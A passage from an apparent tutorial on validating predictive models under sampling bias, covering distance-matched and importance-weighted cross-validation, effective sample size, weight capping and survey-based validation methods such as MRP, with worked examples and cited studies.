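Held-out examples can differ from the target in ways other than distance. Ordinary, group and distance-matched cross-validation all test on the labelled examples, usually once each. In the easy and hard example, 90% of those are easy. If accuracy stays at 95% on easy cases and 60% on hard ones, the estimate is 91.5% however the analyst arranges the folds. Leaving out groups may lower the accuracy on each kind of case, and so happen to bring the estimate nearer to the target accuracy of 77.5%, but it doesn't change the mix of easy and hard cases.

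Zaytar, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *Crop Mapping Evaluation under Sampling Bias*, measured how much error this leaves in crop maps. They used five European regions where official registers record the crop in every declared parcel, so they knew the true accuracy. In each run they drew 1,000 labelled parcels, imitating how field teams choose them, such as by skipping small parcels or staying within one pilot area. A classifier then separated the region's most common crop from all the others.

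The score is macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the two classes. A class's F1 combines the share of its cases that the model finds with the share of the model's predictions of that class that are correct. A perfect model scores 1. The table gives the average overstatement for the selection rule that caused the most trouble in each region.

| Region | Random folds | 5 km blocks | Matched on map distance | Matched on satellite features |
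|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vaucluse | +0.170 | +0.166 | +0.158 | +0.140 |
| Goriška | +0.192 | +0.181 | +0.186 | +0.144 |
| Hérault | +0.119 | +0.115 | +0.118 | +0.110 |
| Bouches-du-Rhône | +0.111 | +0.031 | −0.035 | −0.080 |
| Osnabrück | +0.026 | +0.010 | +0.024 | −0.023 |

In Vaucluse, Goriška and Hérault, where the overstatement was largest, neither holding out blocks nor distance matching removed more than a quarter of the overstatement. The labelled parcels in Goriška and Hérault were mostly large. Leaving out a 5 km block of large parcels tests the model on large parcels in a new place, but gives little information about its accuracy on small ones. In Bouches-du-Rhône, holding out blocks removed most of the overstatement, and matching on satellite features led to an understatement. Zaytar and colleagues chose regions where they expected large gaps, so the overstatement may be smaller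 for other maps.

### One hold-out score, many targets

A hold-out rule estimates accuracy for a particular target, so the same score can be too high for one target and too low for another. Burt, Shen and Broderick (2024), in *Consistent Validation for Predictive Methods in Spatial Settings*, prove a version of this for tests on data that played no part in training. They show that the average error at the test locations need not approach the average error at the target locations, even as test data fill the region ever more densely, because the calculation never uses the target locations.

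Suppose 80% of the buoys used to check a sea temperature forecast are near the coast, where the forecast's average error is 0.5 degrees, and the rest are in the open ocean, where the average error is 1 degree. The average error over all the buoys is 0.6 degrees, which is too high for a harbour and too low for a shipping route across the ocean. Adding buoys in the same proportions would not change this.

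Distance matching does use the target locations, so it can give a different answer for each map. Linnenbrink and colleagues note in the 2024 paper that the method can't be used if the prediction area is unknown, and that a large change in that area may call for a new evaluation. The clinic's 81% also depends on the target, because it was calculated for 30% of future scans coming from known patients. If that share fell to 10%, the expected accuracy would be 77% with the same model and labelled set.

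## Can reweighting correct the estimate?

Reweighting keeps the same hold-out rule but changes how much each test result counts. If the labelled set has too many easy cases, the analyst can give easy results less weight and hard ones more, until the mix matches the target population. This removes the bias if selection for labelling depends only on the inputs and every kind of target case has some chance of being labelled, but it makes the estimate noisier.

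### Importance-weighted cross-validation

Sugiyama and colleagues proposed the method in 2007. The importance weight of a case with inputs x is

w(x) = Q(x) / P(x)

which is how much more common such cases are in the target population than in the labelled set. Weighted LOO multiplies each held-out score by its weight before averaging:

weighted LOO = (1/n) × Σⱼ w(xⱼ) × A(f₋ⱼ(xⱼ), yⱼ)

To see why this works, take one held-out example and the model f trained on the others. The held-out example is an independent draw from P, so its expected weighted score is

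Σ P(x) × P(y | x) × [Q(x) / P(x)] × A(f(x), y)

where the sum runs over all inputs and answers, and P(y | x) is the share of labelled cases with inputs x that have the answer y.

1. P(x) cancels, which leaves Σ Q(x) × P(y | x) × A(f(x), y). This step needs P(x) to be above zero wherever Q(x) is, so the labelled set must cover the whole target population.
2. Under selection on inputs, P(y | x) equals Q(y | x), so one can replace the other. Under label-dependent selection they differ and the proof fails here.
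3. The result is Σ Q(x, y) × A(f(x), y), the accuracy of f on the target population.

The same holds for every example, and so for the average. Weighted LOO therefore estimates how well a model trained on n−1 biased labels would do on the target, which is score b from the audit comparison. The proof assumes independent examples, so weights would not correct the estimate in the five-cluster example, where the training set contains cases closely related to the held-out ones.

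The weights by sampling intensity that de Bruin and colleagues used on maps are an application of the same idea.

### Effective sample size

In the easy and hard example, easy cases are 50% of the target and 90% of the labelled set, so their weight is 0.5 / 0.9 = 0.556. Hard cases get 0.5 / 0.1 = 5. The weighted estimate is

0.9 × 0.556 × 95% + 0.1 × 5 × 60% = 77.5%

which is the true accuracy, whereas ordinary LOO gives 91.5%.

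With 200 labels, however, half of this estimate now rests on 20 hard cases. The effective sample size measures the loss. If every result has the same variance σ², a weighted average has variance σ² × Σw² / (Σw)², and a plain average of m random results has variance σ²/m. The two are equal when

m = (Σw)² / Σw²

Here the weights add up to 180 × 0.556 + 20 × 5 = 200, and their squares add up to 180 × 0.309 + 20 × 25 = 555.6. So m = 200² / 555.6 = 72, and the 200 labels carry about as much information as 72 random ones. (This is the older quantity of that name, not Meng's.)

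Even 72 is a little generous, because hard results are noisier than easy ones and they have the large weights. The precision also depends on how the analyst averages:

| Method with 200 labels | Standard error | Random cases with the same precision |
|---|---|---|
| Divide by the number of labels | 7.6 points | 30 |
| Divide by the sum of the weights | 5.9 points | 50 |
| Divide by the number of labels and subtract a correction | 5.5 points | 57 |

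The formula above, shown in the first row, is exactly unbiased, but its total weight varies by chance. If 25 of the 200 labelled cases are hard instead of the expected 20, the weights add up to 222, and a model that is always right scores 111%. Dividing by the sum of the weights prevents this but introduces a small bias that shrinks as the labelled set grows.

The correction in the third row comes from *Robust importance-weighted cross-validation under sample selection bias* (Kouw, Krijthe and Loog, 2017). True weights average 1 over the labelled distribution, so a sample whose weights average more than 1 has too many heavily weighted cases. The method corrects for this by subtracting β × (w − 1) from each weighted result, where w is the case's weight. The best β is the covariance of the weighted results with the weights, divided by the variance of the weights. In this example β is 0.56.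 Estimating β from the same data brings back a small bias.

Weighting is worthwhile here because it replaces an error of 14 points with a random error of about 5.5. It would not be worthwhile if the model were right on 80% of easy cases and 72.5% of hard ones. Ordinary LOO would then be 3 points too high, and its typical error, including chance, would be about 4 points, compared with about 5 for the weighted estimate.

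The loss in effective sample size can be much worse when the labelled set covers a narrow part of the target. Kouw and colleagues use an example with one input, which is normally distributed in the target population with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The labelled cases centre on −1. If their standard deviation is also 1, 200 labels are worth about 74 random ones. If it is 0.8, they are worth about five, and at about 0.71 or below the variance of the weights is infinite. The effective sample size calculated from the observed weights will usually be higher than the true figure, because few samples contain any of the rare cases with enormous weights.

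### Estimating the weights and limiting them

Analysts seldom know the weights, but they can estimate them from unlabelled target cases. One way is to use the classifier from the two-sample test, which predicts whether a case comes from the labelled set or the target. If the classifier is trained on equal numbers from each, a case's weight is its predicted probability of coming from the target divided by its predicted probability of coming from the labelled set. Of every 60 hard cases in the pooled data, 50 come from the target and 10 from the labelled set, so a hard case's weight is 50/10 = 5. An easy case's weight is 50/90 ≈ 0.556.

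In Sugiyama and colleagues' line-fitting experiment, weights estimated using 100 unlabelled target points gave results very similar to those from the true weights, with slightly larger errors. That experiment had a single input. With many inputs, the weights are harder to estimate well, and mistakes matter most in the weights of rare kinds of cases.

A common way to reduce the noise is to cap the weights. Hou and Xia (2026), in *Nonparametric Goodness-of-fit Testing under Covariate Shift*, cap them when fitting a regression curve and find that this makes its error on the target much more stable. Another way is to raise every weight to a power between 0 and 1, which pulls them all towards 1. Both put back some of the bias. In the easy and hard example with 200 labels, dividing by the sum of the weights gives:

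| Weights | Weight of a hard case | Average estimate | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary LOO) | 1 | 91.5% | 200 |
| Square roots of the true weights | 2.2 | 86.3% | 160 |
| Capped at 3 | 3 | 81.9% | 109 |
| True weights | 5 | 77.5% | 72 |

Whether capping the weights helps depends on the number of labels. If exactly a tenth of the labels are hard, a cap of 3 raises the typical error from 5.5 to 6.1 points with 200 labels, but lowers it from 11.1 to 9.5 with 50. More labels reduce the noise but not the bias from the cap, so the cap should rise as the labelled set grows.

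*Anytime PAC-Bayes for Constrained Density-Ratio Networks under Covariate Shift* (2026) gives a formal reason for such limits by showing that the average squared weight controls both the variance of a weighted score and the effective sample size. According to *Handling covariate shift by model averaging* (2026), the best power depends on things the analyst doesn't know, such as how severe the shift is and how accurate the estimated weights are. People commonly choose the power by weighted cross-validation, which is itself noisy when the weights vary a lot.

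Most theory about estimated weights assumes that the true weights have an upper limit. Liu, Fan and colleagues (2026) drop that assumption in *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation*. In one example, the labelled inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the target has density −log(x), so the weight grows without limit as x approaches 0. Their method estimates the ratio of the target density to the density of a mixture of the target and the labelled set. With a half-and-half mixture, this ratio can never exceed 2. The method then caps the estimate and converts it back into an ordinary weight. In the easy and hard example, hard cases have a share of 0.5 in the target and 0.3 in the mixture, so the ratio is 0.5 / 0.3 = 1.67, which converts back to a weight of 5. They prove that the estimated weights approach the true ones, and that a regression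 fitted with them is close to the best possible, provided the number of unlabelled cases grows fast enough with the number of labelled ones.

Estimating the weights more accurately does not restore the precision lost by reweighting. In the −log(x) example, even perfect weights give an effective sample size of only half the labelled set, though that is tolerable.

### When the weights cannot be right

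In the keyword example, where every harmful message in the labelled set contains the keyword, weighting by inputs makes the estimate worse. Suppose again that 1% of messages are harmful, so that 5.45% of all messages contain the keyword. In the labelled set 52.5% do. Messages with the keyword therefore get a weight of about 0.1 and the rest a weight of about 2. The model's rule, "keyword means harmful", is right on 100 of the 105 labelled messages with the keyword and on all 95 without it. Weighted LOO gives

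5.45% × (100/105) + 94.55% × 100% = 99.7%

Ordinary LOO gives an accuracy of 97.5%, but the true accuracy is 94.6%. Weighting shifts the emphasis to messages without the keyword, where the labelled set is misleading. The estimated recall on harmful messages is 100% with or without the weights, but the true recall is 50%.

Weighting can still work under label-dependent selection if the analyst knows each labelled case's selection probability, including how it depends on the label. In the income survey, LOO estimated 67% accuracy for the model that always predicts "not a high earner", but its true accuracy was 50%. Weighting each respondent by 1 divided by their selection probability gives high earners a weight of 5 (1/0.2) and the others 2.5 (1/0.4), which corrects the estimate to 50%. The analyst can't get these probabilities from unlabelled inputs. Weighting also can't correct for harmful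 messages without the keyword, because their selection probability is zero and the sample contains none to weight.

The same problem arises under selection on inputs when some region of the target has no labels, because P(x) is zero there and the weight is undefined. Suppose that a tenth of the target lies in such a region and that the model is right 90% of the time elsewhere. Its true accuracy could be anything from 81% to 91%. If the analyst divides by the number of labels, weighted LOO gives 81% on average, which treats the model as always wrong in the missing region. Dividing by the sum of the weights instead gives about 90%, which ignores that region. The correct weights for the labelled cases would average 0.9 instead of 1, which is a warning sign.

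*Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (Lawal, Pasbanigoloojeh and Bilbis, 2026) tested a method that depends on the same weights. The method puts a range around each prediction, based on the model's weighted errors on labelled cases, and gives no range when those cases carry too little weight. The ranges should contain the true value 95% of the time. Across seven datasets with severe shifts, such as predicting the strength of concrete older than any tested specimen, the method gave no range for 85% of target cases on average. This happened as often with exact weights as with estimated ones, so the cause was a small effective sample, not poorly estimated weights. For the few concrete cases where the method did give a range, it contained the true value only 67% of the time.

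### Choosing a model's settings

Weighting can also improve the choice between models. In the town and country example with 60% country customers, it correctly estimates accuracy at 74% for rule A and 81% for rule B, so the analyst picks B, whereas ReverseTesting picked A. In Sugiyama and colleagues' line-fitting experiment, weighted cross-validation reduced the average squared error on target points from 0.356 to 0.077, close to the best achievable 0.069.

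Kouw and Loog (2016), in *On Regularization Parameter Estimation under Covariate Shift*, got a less encouraging result. They drew 100 labelled points from two classes centred on −1 and 1, each with variance 1. The target classes had the same centres but variances of up to 4. Kouw and Loog used cross-validation to choose the regularisation strength, and compared it with the strength that gave the lowest error on labelled target data. The table shows averages over 100 repetitions.

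| Variance of the target classes | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best strength for the target | 5 | 102 | 207 | 296 |
| Ordinary cross-validation | 5 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Weighted, true weights | 3 | 46 | 72 | 77 |
| Weighted, nearest-neighbour weights | 4 | 33 | 53 | 64 |

Weighting moved the choice of regularisation in the right direction, but not nearly far enough, even with the true weights. The nearest-neighbour method, which gives more weight to labelled points that are the nearest neighbour of more target points, did nearly as well as the true weights. Two other estimators did much worse, and one of them moved the choice in the wrong direction as the shift grew. Kouw and Loog conclude that weighted cross-validation consistently chooses too little regularisation.

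The experiment probably understates what weighting can do, because it doesn't seem to be a case of selection on inputs. Widening both classes around fixed centres changes the relation between input and class. A labelled point at 2 belongs to the upper class 98% of the time, but a target point at 2 belongs to the upper class only 73% of the time when the target variance is 4. Weighting relies on this relation being the same in both sets. If the target had the same spread of inputs but kept the labelled set's relation, the best strengths would be roughly 40, 75 and 100. The true weights gave 46, 72 and 77, so they came close to the best choice for the problem they can solve.

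Large weights are a problem even when the assumption holds. Kouw and colleagues simulated selection on inputs 100,000 times, with 50 labelled points each time. In the tenth of samples with the most variable weights, the settings chosen by weighted cross-validation did much worse on the target without the correction described above. Over all the samples, the correction made almost no difference. *Effects of sampling skewness of the importance-weighted risk estimator on model selection* (2018) finds that weighted validation chooses too much regularisation for most datasets under selection bias, the opposite of the 2016 result. The direction of the error evidently depends on the problem, so always regularising a little more won't fix it.

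Lawal and colleagues tuned 12 methods using only labelled data. Improvements on that data predicted improvements on the target when the shift was mild, but the two were almost uncorrelated (0.04) when it was severe. Weights could not have helped much in the five datasets where the labelled and target cases did not overlap at all.

### Survey weights and population averages

Work by survey statisticians shows that the right validation method also depends on what the predictions are for. Pollsters often use a model fitted to an unrepresentative sample to estimate a population average, such as the share of people who support a policy. In multilevel regression and poststratification (MRP), they fit a model that predicts the answer from traits like age and education, predict the average answer for every combination of traits (a cell), and average those predictions, weighting each cell by its census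 count.

Kuh, Kennedy and colleagues (2022), in *Using leave-one-out cross-validation (LOO) in a multilevel regression…*, tested whether LOO can identify the best multilevel regression model. They simulated 100 populations of 10,000 people and took a biased sample of 1,000 from each. Of four traits, one strongly affected both a person's answer and their chance of being sampled, and another strongly affected only the answer. They fitted 15 models with different combinations of traits, and scored each with ordinary LOO and with a version that multiplies each person's score by a survey weight. Each person's score was based on the probability the model gave to their actual answer.

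Ordinary and weighted LOO both agreed well with the models' true quality at predicting individuals in the population, with correlations of 0.96 and 0.97. The paper reports these as negative numbers because a low value of its quality measure is good. Weighting did correct one mistake by ordinary LOO, which ranked models that used the trait affecting only the answer above models that used the trait affecting both, although the two groups of models predicted individuals in the population equally well.

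For the population average, the correlations were only 0.53 and 0.69. Both versions ranked the best and worst models correctly but put those in between in the wrong order. A model that ignores a trait unrelated to selection predicts too high for some people and too low for others, and these errors largely cancel in the average. If the ignored trait also affects selection, the errors don't cancel, because the sample contains too many people of one kind. LOO scores each person's prediction separately, so both models score worse for their individual errors, whether or not those errors cancel in the average.

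*Model validation for aggregate inferences in out-of-sample prediction* (Kennedy, Vehtari and Gelman, 2024) gives an example in which the model that predicts individuals better estimates their average worse. Two people each have a true value of 0. One model predicts 0 and 1 for them, and another predicts −2 and 2. The first model has the smaller average squared error, 0.5 against 4, but it estimates the average as 0.5, while the second estimates it correctly as 0.

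Their remedy is to add up the errors before squaring them:

error = Σⱼ Nⱼ × (predicted shareⱼ − observed shareⱼ) / Σⱼ Nⱼ

where Nⱼ is the number of people in cell j of the population. To keep the test honest, they leave out one whole cell at a time, refit the model and predict the missing cell. In their simulations, scores that add up the errors first ranked the models in the right order, though they understated the size of the error. The method requires at least one respondent in every cell, which real surveys with many traits rarely have. Where a cell is empty, Kennedy and colleagues compare the model with the predictions of a larger reference model, so the result depends on how good that model is.

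Weighted LOO is therefore the better choice when people will act on each prediction, as with a spam filter or a loan decision. Leaving out cells suits a poll, where only the total matters. The two methods can rank the same models differently.

Surveys also have structure that random folds ignore. A typical design divides the population into strata, such as regions, and samples from all of them. Within each stratum it picks a few clusters, such as schools, and interviews people there. Iparragirre, Lumley and colleagues (2023), in *Variable selection with LASSO regression for complex survey data*, developed design-based cross-validation for this situation. As *Survey Statistics* summarises it, the method follows three rules:

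1. Keep every cluster whole, in a single fold.
2. Reject any split that puts an entire stratum into one fold.
3. Adjust the weights so that each part of the sample still represents the population.

The analyst trains with the adjusted weights and uses them to average the held-out errors. The method combines group hold-out with importance weighting, using weights from the survey's records of who could have been selected. Its goal is good individual predictions across the population, and Iparragirre and colleagues use it mainly to decide how many inputs a model should keep. In their simulations it did considerably better than ordinary cross-validation. *Addressing Complex Sampling Designs in the Development of Regression Models* (Iparragirre, Barrio and Arostegui, 2025) adds that its advantage over weighted cross-validation with random folds grows as members of a cluster become more alike.

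The weights seem to matter more than the clusters. Thomas Lumley writes in the blog post *Crossvalidation in complex survey data* (2024) that splitting clusters across folds leads to models that are too complex, but that ignoring the weights does much more harm. But sometimes the choice of method hardly matters. *Digital Divide* (2023), a study of internet use in Canada, used the design-based method to check ten-fold cross-validation, and the two led to very similar results.

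Iparragirre and colleagues built the method for probability samples, where the designers set each person's chance of selection. Most labelled datasets in machine learning have no record of these chances. *Survey Statistics* suggests that the rules about clusters and strata might be useful for online polls and other samples without known probabilities, but reports finding no studies that had tried them with MRP.
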